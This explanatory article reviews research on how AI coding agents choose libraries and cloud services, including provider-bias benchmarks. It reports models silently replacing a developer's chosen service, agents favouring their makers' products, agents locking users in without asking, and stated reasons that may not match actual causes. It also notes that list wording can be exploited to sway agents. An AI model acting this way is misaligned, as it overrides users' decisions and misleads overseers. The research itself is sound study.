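When Claude Code and Codex both picked products, they often picked different ones. For sending text messages and notifications, Claude Code chose Twilio 59% of the time, while Codex chose custom code 27% of the time, Twilio 25% and OneSignal 21%. For running JavaScript, Claude Code favoured Bun (63%) and Codex favoured Node.js (50%). Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, but these counts can't show whether the acquisition influenced Claude Code's picks, because Bun's documentation or its share of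 the training data could produce the same gap.

The type of project again affected the agents' choices, and sometimes led them to the same tool. In the Rails project, both usually chose Rack::Attack, a library that limits how many requests a visitor can make. It accounted for 80% of Codex's picks and 73% of Claude Code's. Rails developers customarily use Rack::Attack for this, while the Python project had less of a customary choice and the agents' picks varied more.

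The language of the request can also affect which tools agents pick. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, asked 60 questions in English and again in Chinese. In July 2026 they collected 1,860 responses from Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and two models from Chinese companies, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each running in its maker's coding agent. They chose categories in which Chinese companies offer a serious alternative, such as maps, payments and cloud storage.

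When requests were in English, companies that mainly serve mainland China made up less than 2% of every model's picks, including those of the two Chinese models. When requests were in Chinese, these companies made up 20% of Sonnet 5's picks, 26% of Kimi K3's and 31% of GLM-5.2's. No request mentioned China, and all came from US IP addresses.

Translating a question changed the top pick in 30% of cases for Sonnet 5, 47% for Kimi K3 and 61% for GLM-5.2. These figures overstate the effect of language, because the top pick also changed between two runs of the same request, in about 21%, 30% and 35% of cases respectively. The effect of language is therefore closer to 10 points for Sonnet 5, 18 for Kimi K3 and 26 for GLM-5.2.

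Much of the change looks sensible. When the three models were asked in Chinese how to send text messages, just over half of each model's picks were Chinese services, and their answers mentioned that Google's notification service doesn't reach Android phones in China. Answers in Chinese also tended to add options rather than replace them. More than half of those from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and 28% of those from Sonnet 5, gave separate recommendations for users in China and users overseas.

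The models were in effect using the language of the request as evidence about the user. That evidence is decent for a developer in Shanghai but misleading for a Chinese-speaking developer in Munich. Ong and Vikati didn't try other languages, so we don't know whether a model would pick a German storage company if the bookkeeping firm's developer wrote her request in German.

Ong and Vikati's method had improved since February. Two "coders" (people or processes) independently read a sample of 60 responses and agreed on the main pick in 59. In February, Claude Code had extracted the picks from its own responses, and a manual check of 50 found about 85% accurate. An error rate of 15% can't overturn a result like GitHub Actions at 94%, but it could easily change which tool leads in a category like background jobs, where the favourite had 14 picks and the runner-up 13.

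### Whether a recommendation predicts what the agent uses

Ong and Vikati's February study extracted tool picks from the text of each response, although they write that they "recorded what it installed". Many of the requests only asked for advice. In one of their examples, Claude Code was asked which database to use and recommended PostgreSQL with Drizzle, a library for accessing databases. The study recorded Drizzle as the pick. In another example, which Amplifying presented in July as Sonnet 4.5 choosing Redis, the model was still asking for permission to edit the files.

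Mixing recommendations with actions is a problem because models often don't use what they recommend, as an earlier experiment found. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered written requests with code and had no tools or existing project to look at.

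The researchers described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, mostly because they need high speed or close control of memory. One was a trading platform that must react with very little delay. They asked each model 100 times to "write the initial code" for each project and counted the languages it used. In separate conversations, they asked the same models to rank the best languages for each project, and averaged three rankings.

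The language a model recommended first was also the one it used most in only 7 of the 40 model-project pairs (eight models, five projects). Python was the most-used language in 23 pairs (58%), though the models rarely ranked it highly and sometimes left it off their lists. No model wrote anything in Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

Twist and colleagues interpret this as inconsistency, since a model that can name a suitable language doesn't apply that knowledge when it writes code. Another possible explanation is that someone who asks a chatbot for "initial code" may want a short, readable sketch, which Python suits, whereas a question about the best language invites an answer about the finished product. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, a developer who approves the language a model recommends and then lets it write the code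 could get code in a different language.

The agreement was somewhat better for libraries. For web scrapers (programs that collect data from websites), five of the eight models ranked libraries in an order that correlated significantly with how often they used them, but none did for databases or web servers. A coding agent that inspects the project before writing may well be more consistent than these models. Still, the February figures combine requests like "what should i use" with requests like "add user authentication", and the second kind is better evidence of what Claude Code will do unprompted.

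### Narrow defaults in varied projects

Twist and colleagues also concluded that models draw on a narrow set of libraries. They took 525 small Python tasks from a public benchmark, excluding any whose description named a library used in its reference solution, and told each model to use an outside library. Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries across all the tasks. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it.

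The NumPy result is fairly strong evidence of overuse, though a reference solution is only one of several good answers. The count of 32 to 39 libraries is much weaker evidence than it looks. The reference solutions to the same 525 tasks use 34 libraries in total, so the models' choices were about as varied.

Open-ended requests give better evidence of narrowness. When the models had to start a web server in Python, 88% of responses used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, which appeared in 2018 and was gaining users faster. To start a database project, all eight models used SQLAlchemy in 99 to 100% of their responses. Twist and colleagues measured how fast a library was gaining users by its stars on GitHub, which they admit is an imperfect guide. A newer library with many stars isn't necessarily the better choice, since developers have had more time to fix the faults in an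 older one.

Agents' choices look very different in real projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests that five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, had submitted to 1,832 public repositories. It searched the changed lines for import statements, which specify the libraries a file uses, and the manifest files for new dependencies.

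Twist and Zhang found that 29.5% of the agents' pull requests imported at least one library, and 1.3% added a new dependency to the project. In total, the agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries. Twist and Zhang contrast this with the narrow preferences in the earlier experiment, and suggest that seeing a whole project leads agents to use a broader range of libraries.

The two findings are compatible because an agent working in an existing project can import libraries that somebody else chose. If an agent fixed one bug in each of 1,000 projects, and each project used a different library for handling dates, the agent would import 1,000 different libraries without choosing any of them. The same agent could still install the same date library in every new project it started. Counting distinct imports across 1,832 repositories therefore mostly measures how varied the repositories are.

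The dependencies the agents added should show their defaults more clearly. These were also varied, with 1,119 different packages among 2,128 additions, but the agents worked in four programming languages, each with its own libraries. Much of the variety also came from a few pull requests that created entire new projects and added many packages at once. A new project needs different libraries for jobs such as testing and web requests, so agents could add many different packages even if they always chose the same one for each job.

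The 1.3% figure also needs some caution. In the JavaScript and TypeScript projects, only 9 of 7,480 pull requests added a dependency, although 38% imported an outside library. Those nine added 95 packages, more than ten each on average, which suggests they were setting up new projects. The search may have recognised complete new manifest files but missed many single lines added to existing ones. Twist and Zhang checked 100 changes by hand in each language, too few to show much about something that happens once in 800 pull requests. The rates in Python (2.8%) and C# (6.1%) are probably more reliable, and they are still low.

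Many pull requests fix a bug or edit a few lines and need no new library, whoever writes them, so a low rate doesn't show that the agents were writing features from scratch either. Twist and Zhang suspect that agents add fewer dependencies than people do, and mention that agents often have trouble installing packages. However, they didn't collect a matching set of pull requests by people.

Amplifying's studies lack a human comparison too. Redux got zero picks in February even though many developers use it, but nobody gave those developers the same browser app and asked what they would install. The studies compare agents with other agents, with earlier models and with themselves under a different wording. These comparisons can show that a default exists and how firm it is, but not whether it differs from what the user would have chosen. For example, GitHub Actions' 94% pick rate might only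 mean that nearly everyone would have picked it.

The choice of test projects also exaggerates how much agents decide. Ong and Vikati chose theirs to cover common types of program, but all four were new, and new projects leave the most decisions open. The bookkeeping firm's website already has a database, a host and a login system, so an agent adding invoice uploads will find most of the decisions already made. A firm that opens a coding agent in an empty folder is in the position those studies describe. The agent may choose a dozen defaults in one afternoon, and every agent that later works on the project will find them in the code.

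## Do models favour their own maker's services?

Google makes the Gemini models and also sells cloud storage. If Gemini put the Munich firm's invoices in Google's storage, Google would earn money. That choice alone wouldn't show provider bias, a systematic preference for one company's services when comparable ones would do. Google's storage is popular, and a model from an unrelated company might have picked it too.

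### Replacing a service already in the code

*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) opens with an experience of one of the researchers, who was writing a program to control smart-home devices by voice. The program used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition framework, and the researcher asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a bug. Only a few lines were missing, but Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, which the researchers describe as a paid service that their organisation didn't fund. GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the bug when given the same request.

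To find out how common this was, the researchers tested those two models and five others: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. Newer models have superseded all seven, so the rates below are a poor guide to current behaviour. In the test, the models answered written requests with code and did not work as coding agents.

The 17,014 requests covered 30 scenarios, such as cloud hosting, payments and speech recognition. Some asked for new code. Others supplied a program that already used a particular service and asked the model to debug it, translate it from Python into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove unused code. GPT-4o wrote these programs, which together used at least five services for each scenario.

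In 571,057 usable answers to requests that came with a program, the models replaced the program's service with another provider's 11,582 times (2.0%). The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Debugging and translation led to the most replacements, probably because they often involve rewriting existing lines. The rate was 0.3% when the task was to add tests or a feature.

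Even a 2% rate matters, because a service already in the code is good evidence of what the developer wants. No real developer had chosen the services in this experiment, but in a working project the same answer would override a developer's decision. The developer could also miss the change. When Zhang and colleagues showed people code with a replaced service, 87% didn't notice and accepted the code.

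An instruction can reduce replacements if it is specific. Several were tested on a smaller set of requests, about half of which had been picked because they triggered replacements, so the starting rates were between 25% and 39% instead of the normal 2%. Telling the models to use the service in the code cut the rates to between 3% and 15%, but asking for a fair and objective answer raised them in all seven models.

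Replacements went to Google most often, but only 14.9% of the time. The model with the highest replacement rate came from Anthropic, which doesn't run a general cloud business. Most of these replacements therefore weren't cases of a model promoting its maker.

The results for new-code requests were also mixed. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech-recognition answers, although the two companies are unrelated. In the 15 scenarios where Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had a suitable service, most models preferred Amazon's. Gemini favoured Google's in 8 of the 15, which looks like favouritism, but Meta's Llama also preferred Google's services to Amazon's.

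Popularity doesn't fully explain these preferences either. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that put Amazon's share of the cloud market at 32% and Microsoft's at 23%. In the models' code for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was a little over 30% and Microsoft's was 2%. Market share is a crude comparison, since it measures what companies spend on all their systems rather than what a developer would pick for a short Python program.

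### Subtracting what other models would choose

A fairer test of favouritism compares a model with others whose makers have nothing to gain. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, VIBench. It is named after vertical integration bias, which the paper defines as provider bias that benefits a model's own maker or a close partner.

In each of VIBench's 20 scenarios, several companies sell a documented service that could do the job. For file storage, the options include Amazon's S3, Google Cloud Storage, Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage, Alibaba's OSS and IBM's Cloud Object Storage. Each scenario has four small tasks, and one of the storage tasks is to upload a file, much as the bookkeeping firm's website has to do.

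The researchers tested ten models affiliated with clouds in the study, two each from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. As controls, they used one model each from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which they classed as unaffiliated.

In direct generation, the model answers one request with one piece of code. Catal and colleagues phrased each task as a plain instruction, as a program with gaps, and as an instruction followed by a list of suitable services. Every model answered each version five times, for a total of 15,600 answers.

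In the agent runs, the model worked inside OpenCode, a coding agent that isn't tied to any model's maker, and created ten files. Four of these matched the tasks from direct generation, two were helper files, and four did later jobs unrelated to the first four. In the messaging scenario, for example, the agent first wrote code for sending and receiving messages, and later wrote files that summarised messages, checked them for unsafe content, translated them and stored records. Seven affiliated models and the three controls could do this work and completed 2,000 runs.

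The researchers searched the code for signs of each provider, such as the names of its libraries. When a file used more than one provider, they divided the credit equally. They then calculated, for each scenario s,

δ(s) = p(model, s) − p(controls, s)

where p is the share of credit that went to the affiliated company. A model's overall score is the average of δ over the scenarios, weighted by the number of files in each.

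Suppose a company, Alder, makes a model and sells cloud services. The model writes five code files that handle document uploads. Three use only Alder, one uses only its competitor Birch, and one uses both. Alder gets 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 credits out of 5, or 70%. If Alder gets 6 credits across the controls' 15 files, or 40%, the model's score for uploads is +30 percentage points.

In a messaging scenario with the same number of files, the model chose Alder 20% of the time and the controls chose it 30% of the time, for a score of −10. Overall, the model chose Alder 45% of the time and the controls chose it 35% of the time, for a score of +10. Most of the model's 45% is therefore not evidence of favouritism. The overall score also doesn't show that the model chose its maker's messaging service less often than the controls did.

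### Which models favoured their makers

The table gives each model's score in percentage points. In the agent runs, it covers only the four files that match the direct tasks.

| Model | Affiliated with | Direct generation | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft and OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft and OpenAI | +0.5 (not significant) | +6.9 |
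| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested |

Six of the ten models significantly favoured their affiliated company in direct generation. Two showed no clear effect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova-2 Lite chose their makers' services less often than the controls did. Nova-2 Lite, an Amazon model, gave Google 44.7% of the credit and Amazon 11.8%.

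That result also casts doubt on the largest score in direct generation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's +18.8. Gemini chose Google 47.0% of the time, barely more often than Nova-2 Lite did, and IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small chose it 41.7% of the time. Gemini's score is large partly because the three controls happened to choose Google less often. The study's significance tests account for variation between answers, but not for how the baseline might change with three different controls.

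The agent runs provide much stronger evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Google 71.4% of the credit there, while other companies' models gave it at most 41.8%. Nova Pro gave Amazon 53.1%, and other companies' models gave it at most 28.4%. But GPT-5.4's result depends heavily on the baseline. Its score falls from +6.9 to +1.6 when it is compared with DeepSeek's model alone.

Catal and colleagues repeated the agent runs using different software, the OpenAI Agents SDK. Scores were again high for Gemini 2.5 Flash (+37.2), Nova Pro (+22.9) and GPT-5.4 Mini (+14.5). Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to +8.1, and GPT-5.4's rose to +9.5. Granite and Qwen, which had the smallest effects in the earlier runs, scored close to zero (+0.2 and −0.9). Together, the results suggest that some models strongly favour their makers when working as agents, and others only slightly or not at all.

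The reason scores are higher in agent runs is less clear. An agent might use its preferred provider throughout a project to keep the files consistent, which would turn a mild preference into a strong one. The mix of requests also differed, because the agent runs had no partly written programs to complete. When only plain instructions are compared, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose only from +30.9 to +39.3, while Nova Pro's rose from +4.9 to +51.0.

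Listing the alternatives had no consistent effect. In direct generation, it removed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for Google (−3.5, not significant) but increased Nova Pro's preference for Amazon. In the agent runs, it cut Nova Pro's score from +51.0 to +10.6 and left Gemini 2.5 Flash's almost unchanged.

The agents' choices depended heavily on the order of the list. In an extra experiment with four of the affiliated models, they chose the affiliated service 67.3% of the time when it came first and 30.2% when it came last. When the researchers left it off the list, the rate fell to 0.7%, although the agents could still use unlisted services. A preference that changes this much with the list is weak, at least when the agents are given one. But the experiment moved only the affiliated service, so a competitor's service might have gained just as much from being listed first.

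### Whether the first choice spreads

A preference for one provider does more harm if it spreads through a project. Catal and colleagues therefore measured what they call persistence, which is the affiliated company's share of the credit in the four unrelated later files when the agent's first file used that company.

| Model | Runs whose first file used the affiliated company | Its share of the later files in those runs |
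|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 149 of 197 | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 81 of 198 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 9 of 198 | 77.8% |
| Nova Pro | 109 of 193 | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 of 198 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 102 of 195 | 51.2% |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 7 of 162 | 14.3% |

These figures describe the finished projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash started with Google in three runs out of four, and in those runs it used Google for nearly everything afterwards. The figure for Qwen is much less certain because it comes from only nine runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 100%.

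High persistence doesn't show that the first choice caused the later ones. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash uses Google for 88% of translation and summary files even when its first file used Amazon. Then only about two points of the 90.3% persistence would come from the first choice, and the rest would reflect the model's ordinary preference for Google in those jobs. The study doesn't report this comparison or the persistence of the control models. A better experiment would assign the first file's provider at random and measure how often later files use the same one.

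The tasks in the later files may also favour affiliated services. Many of these files summarise, translate or check text, which a language model can do. The researchers count OpenAI's API as part of the Microsoft and OpenAI group, so a GPT model that calls another GPT model for a summary adds to its persistence.

Using one provider throughout can be good engineering too. The bookkeeping firm would have one account, one bill and one set of passwords to protect. But it would also be more locked in, because leaving would mean replacing the translation and search features along with the storage. A developer who knew about both effects might accept the trade, but an agent that makes that trade one file at a time never asks her to decide.

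### What the scores leave open

VIBench compares models with each other, so its scores don't measure how far a model's choices differ from its user's. A firm that uses Gemini may well already have a Google Cloud account, in which case Gemini's tendency to choose Google services would suit it. But the test requests contained no information about the user, so the models weren't responding to evidence of an existing account.

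The requests also told the model to use an outside service and make it identifiable in the code, so it couldn't save files on the server's disk, write the feature itself or ask a question. Agents in ordinary projects do all of these, which gives provider bias fewer chances to affect the code. All the code was in Python, and the results could differ in languages where one company's tools are more common.

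The link between maker and service is weaker for OpenAI's models than for the others. In most scenarios, the service counted as OpenAI's belongs to Microsoft, its partner and investor, and the two companies changed the terms of their partnership during the study. OpenAI gains little directly when a developer stores files with Microsoft. GPT-5.4 Mini's +18.2 may therefore reflect something other than self-interest, and GPT-5.4's weak result doesn't rule out a preference for products that OpenAI owns outright.

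Catal and colleagues tested no Anthropic models, so their results don't cover Claude Code. Claude Code often chooses Bun, which Anthropic owns. In Amplifying's comparison of Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, Codex recommended Statsig 27% of the time and Claude Code never picked it. Statsig is a product-testing tool that OpenAI agreed to buy in 2025. Both patterns fit favouritism, but the comparison included no agent from a third company to serve as a baseline, so it can't show whether Codex chooses Statsig unusually often or Claude Code unusually rarely.

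A high VIBench score could have at least three causes. A company might have deliberately trained its model to promote its services. It might have trained the model on more or better examples of its own services without meaning to influence anyone's choices, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues raise about Google. Or it might have adapted the model to work with its other products, giving the model more practice with the company's own tools. A high score doesn't show which of these happened, and Catal and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of intent.

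Models from the same company differ in how much they favour its services, which is some evidence against a uniform policy of promotion. Amazon probably didn't intend Nova-2 Lite to choose Google nearly four times as often as Amazon. A company could still have intended a particular model to favour its services, but outsiders would need the training data or internal documents to tell.

### When the service comes with the agent

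On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced Dots, a line of always-on agents for everyday tasks and longer projects. They run on the GPT-6 Astra model, and each has its own cloud computer, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. In *What Dots Actually Choose*, Amplifying tested what Dots use to build apps and found that they defaulted to OpenAI's own platform, which runs on Cloudflare's technology, instead of separate outside services.

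ChatGPT includes Sites, a feature for making and publishing websites. OpenAI's *building a shareable site* describes how a user can mention Sites in a conversation about a trip and get a website with a shared itinerary and expenses. An agent that uses Sites is using a built-in tool, so its choice reflects OpenAI's product design and is weak evidence of which host GPT-6 Astra would pick in a neutral setting. To measure the model's bias, researchers would have to run it in an independent agent with no built-in host, such as OpenCode, and compare its choices with those of models unaffiliated with OpenAI.

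Bundling can help the user. *Dots vs. Muse for Developers* (Amplifying, 2026) compares how Dots and Muse, Meta's competing agent, handled the same app request. Dots published the app through Sites. Muse built apps that ran on a local server and tried to open temporary connections to them from the internet, but didn't finish making them publicly accessible. Someone who wants a working web address the same day and has no hosting account would probably prefer what Dots did, even after studying the alternatives.

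The Munich firm would not, because if its developer asked a Dot to build the invoice page and it stored the files on OpenAI's platform, the firm would break its promise to keep customers' documents with its German hosting company. The breach would be the same whether the product's design or the model's bias caused it. But the developer could find out about a bundled host by reading the product's description before she started. She couldn't detect provider bias from one project, because it shows up only across many runs and in comparison with other models.

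## Where do an agent's defaults come from?

Claude Code often picks Stripe, PostgreSQL and GitHub Actions. The possible causes are how often the model saw a tool in training, how well it can use the tool, whether the tool existed when the training data ended, what later training rewarded, and how the options are presented. These are hard to tell apart because a popular tool usually has the advantage on several of them at once. Favouritism towards Anthropic's own services can't explain these picks, because Anthropic doesn't own any of the three.

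### How often the model has seen the tool

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, including a lot of public code. If most of the Python database projects in that collection use the library SQLAlchemy, the model learns to predict SQLAlchemy when it starts a database project, even if it has never compared SQLAlchemy with other libraries.

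*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warned that code-writing models might entrench established packages and might lack information about newer ones. The paper introduced Codex, a model whose name OpenAI later gave to its coding agent. In 100 short completions, Codex suggested TensorFlow six times and PyTorch three times. The two machine-learning libraries are rough substitutes, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

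An experiment in Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues' *BiasBusters* (2025) gives much better evidence that training text shapes a model's choices. The researchers further trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) of guides, release notes and blog posts that another model had written to mention one API repeatedly. Qwen3-8B then had to choose between that API and four others that also detect what language a text is in. The API's share of choices rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the extra training, and ended at 12.8%.

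Exposure caused the rise, because only the training had changed. But even after the added exposure, this API's share was below the 20% that an even split among the five APIs would have given it, so something other than exposure kept its share down.

Raw frequency in training data also doesn't explain why models pass over famous tools. In Amplifying's July data, Fable 5 named the email service SendGrid in 55% of its answers about email but never picked it. It also named MUI, a library of ready-made buttons and menus, in 62% of answers in that category without ever picking it. A model that simply repeated the most common tool would probably use both. Models may instead favor tools that appear often in recent projects like the one at hand. Researchers could test this on a model with public training data by counting how often each tool appears in similar projects and comparing the counts with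 the model's picks.

### How well the model can use it

Models write better code with some tools than with others, so an agent that sticks to familiar tools may be making a sound choice. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. (The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of the rich to get richer.) They gave five models 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, asked for solutions in nine languages, and submitted each of the 135,495 programs once to the site's automatic judge.

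The table shows the percentage of programs accepted, for three of the models and seven of the languages.

| Language | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.8 | 67.9 | 42.0 |
| Java | 79.4 | 68.7 | 45.5 |
| C | 67.8 | 58.6 | 38.4 |
| Go | 76.8 | 50.2 | 39.2 |
| Rust | 71.2 | 51.8 | 24.1 |
| Erlang | 24.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Racket | 20.8 | 17.1 | 2.0 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that a language's popularity predicts success better than the model's capability does. For the best model, their numbers support something narrower. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 76% in the five languages they class as popular and 74% in Go and Rust, so nearly all of its gap comes from Erlang and Racket. (They report an average gap of 44.8 points between popular and less popular languages for this model, but the pass rates in their own table give 28.)

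Most of the failures in Erlang and Racket were programs that didn't compile. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 2,824 Erlang programs that failed this way and 38 that passed. The researchers infer that the models had too little training data in these languages to learn their basic rules. That is plausible, but two of the five models scored exactly zero in Erlang, even on easy problems, so the format of the answers may also have contributed. A script extracted the code and stripped out comments before submitting it.

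A second experiment, closer to a coding agent's work, used three AI programming tools, running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, to build 17 ordinary applications with each of six combinations of frameworks. The user wrote no code and only pasted error messages back. Django, React with Express, and Vue with Spring Boot often succeeded within one to three attempts. Svelte with FastAPI and SolidJS with Actix often needed more than five, or never worked. Svelte and FastAPI each have about as many GitHub stars as Django but far fewer Stack Overflow questions, so the amount of written help may matter more than current popularity.

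All of these models have newer successors, and the gaps may well have narrowed. Any remaining gap is a legitimate reason to prefer the tool the agent knows better. Suppose the Munich firm's developer reads that SolidJS would suit her upload page slightly better than React. If the agent needs eight rounds of correction with SolidJS and two with React, at 15 minutes each, SolidJS will take her an extra hour and a half, and every later change may take longer too. Because she is relying on the agent, she should choose React, though an expert who planned to write the page himself could reasonably choose SolidJS.

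None of this shows that models choose tools because they can use them well. Gu and colleagues specified the language or framework and measured the models' success, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of AI from existing popularity. A better test would be to improve a model's skill with a rare framework, for example by training it further on exercises, and then check whether it starts choosing that framework unprompted. The exercises would also show the model the framework's name more often, so a comparison group would need to read about the framework equally often without practising it.

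### What the model has never seen

A model's training data ends on a cutoff date. Unless the agent searches the web or reads documentation, it can't pick a tool released after that date, however popular the tool has become, and it may keep installing versions that have since gone out of date. It is also less likely to pick a tool released just before the cutoff, because the training data contains little code that uses it. Agents working from memory should start picking a tool released after the cutoff only when they run on a newer model whose training data includes it.

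The three older models that Amplifying tested have a cutoff of August 2025, five months before that of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The difference in cutoff can't explain the largest change between the two groups, the increase in custom code, because Redis (2009) and the feature-flag service LaunchDarkly (2014) were both available long before either cutoff.

Models with the same cutoff can also prefer different brands. On 248 identical requests, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed 95% of the time on whether to build or buy, but only 80% of the time on the exact tool. When asked for a feature-flag service, Fable 5 picked PostHog all nine times, while Opus 4.8 picked PostHog five times, LaunchDarkly three times and Statsig once.

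Amplifying infers that training data from the same period doesn't determine which brand a model chooses. The feature-flag answers support this, but the 15-point gap is less informative than it looks. If two models answer partly at random, they will agree more often on a yes-or-no question than on a choice among a dozen brands. Some disagreement is also noise, since a single model sometimes changes its pick when given the same request again.

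Newer tools may face a growing disadvantage. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports 986 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, 99.1% below the 2022 level. The decline began years before ChatGPT. If developers no longer ask in public how to use a new library, future models will have less text to learn it from, even when their training cutoff is recent.

### What later training rewards

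After the first stage of training, companies adjust their models with rewards. For code, one method is to have a model attempt a task in a closed environment, then test the result and reinforce whatever passes. If that environment has no internet access, a program that depends on a hosted database will fail, while one that keeps its data in a local file can pass. Over many rounds, the model might learn to avoid outside services, even for users who could easily open an account.

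The idea that later training shapes models' preferences is a hypothesis. Twist and colleagues mention it only as one possible source, and Blankenstein and colleagues leave to future work the effect of a related method, which rewards answers that people prefer.

The hypothesis fits the rise in custom code between model generations, but so does the simpler explanation that newer models are better at writing whole features. It fits payments less well, because Stripe requires an account and Fable 5 still picked it in all 21 of its identifiable payment answers. Perhaps the habit appears only where an agent can feasibly write a substitute, which it can't do for a card network. Researchers could test the hypothesis by training two copies of an open model on the same tasks, one with working accounts for outside services and one without, and comparing how often each copy writes its own code instead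 of using a service.

Fable 5's stated reason for writing its own login code was that "Supabase needs an account and API keys only you can create". Amplifying accepts this reason as stated and concludes that "Signup friction alone cost the pick." The obstacle is real, because opening an account may require a person to accept a contract or enter credit card details.

The explanation is still weak evidence of what caused the choice. A model produces its explanation as it produces any other text, and a sensible reason would fit the context whether or not it influenced the code. Twist and colleagues found that models often don't use the tools they recommend, which is another reason for caution. The requirement can't have been decisive in general, since Fable 5 made Supabase its main pick 33 times in the same study.

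Researchers could learn more by removing the need to sign up. They could repeat the login request 50 times with a working Supabase account available and 50 times without one. If Supabase's share rose from 10% without the account to 60% with it, sign-up would look like a cause of the agent's choice. But they couldn't leave the account's keys in the project's files, because the agent might take them as a sign that the owner wants Supabase. Giving the agent a general way to open accounts with any provider would avoid that hint.

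### How the options are presented

When an agent reads search results or a list of available tools, the list itself can affect its choice. Blankenstein and colleagues measured this with APIs from an online marketplace. They assembled ten groups of five APIs. The APIs in each group do the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and any of them could answer each of the group's 100 requests. Seven models read the descriptions and picked one API per request. The researchers ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every API came first once.

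Their measure of bias is the distance from an even split:

δ(API) = ½ · Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

K is the number of APIs in the group and Pᵢ is the share of choices that API i receives. If one API gets 60% and the other four get 10% each, the score is ½ · (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to make the shares equal. A second score, δ(position), measures how unevenly the choices are spread across positions in the list, and the combined score is the average of the two. The table shows five of the models.

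| Model | API bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |

These combined scores are high, since a model that always picked the same API would score 0.8 for API bias, 0 for position bias and 0.4 combined. DeepSeek's model had the weakest preference for particular APIs and the strongest for particular positions. The researchers also found that models generally relied more on the order of the list when no API stood out.

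The wording of an API's description also affected how often models chose it. Of the seven features the researchers examined, the description's similarity to the user's request best predicted how often models chose the API, while promotional words had little consistent effect. Together, the seven features explained less than 40% of the variation. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular APIs in each group, about a third of Gemini's choices shifted on average. The swap reversed the two APIs' popularity in one group and had almost no effect in another. Sellers and attackers can exploit these effects to get agents to choose their products.

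In the proposed remedy, a small model lists the APIs that can do the job, and a program picks one at random. This cut GPT-4.1 mini's combined bias from 0.380 to 0.094. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable API, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones.

An even split is a reasonable standard for a marketplace, where sellers want equal treatment, but it makes little sense for a single project. If an agent picked a storage provider at random every time it needed storage, the bookkeeping firm could end up with accounts at five companies. The APIs were also equivalent only in that they could all answer the requests, and they may have differed in price, speed or reliability. The scores therefore show how easily the presentation of a list can sway a model, but they don't measure how often the model chooses something its user wouldn't.

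The way options are presented probably has little effect on what agents choose in an empty project, where they usually work from memory rather than a list. It matters more when an agent searches for packages or cloud services, as Catal and colleagues found when they moved a company's service up and down a list.

### Do defaults reinforce themselves?

If agents pick popular tools, they produce more code that uses those tools. Model makers may then train on that code, which may lead the next generation of agents to pick the same tools even more often. GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* makes a similar argument about programming languages. Andrea Griffiths of GitHub calls this a "convenience loop", according to InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"* (2026).

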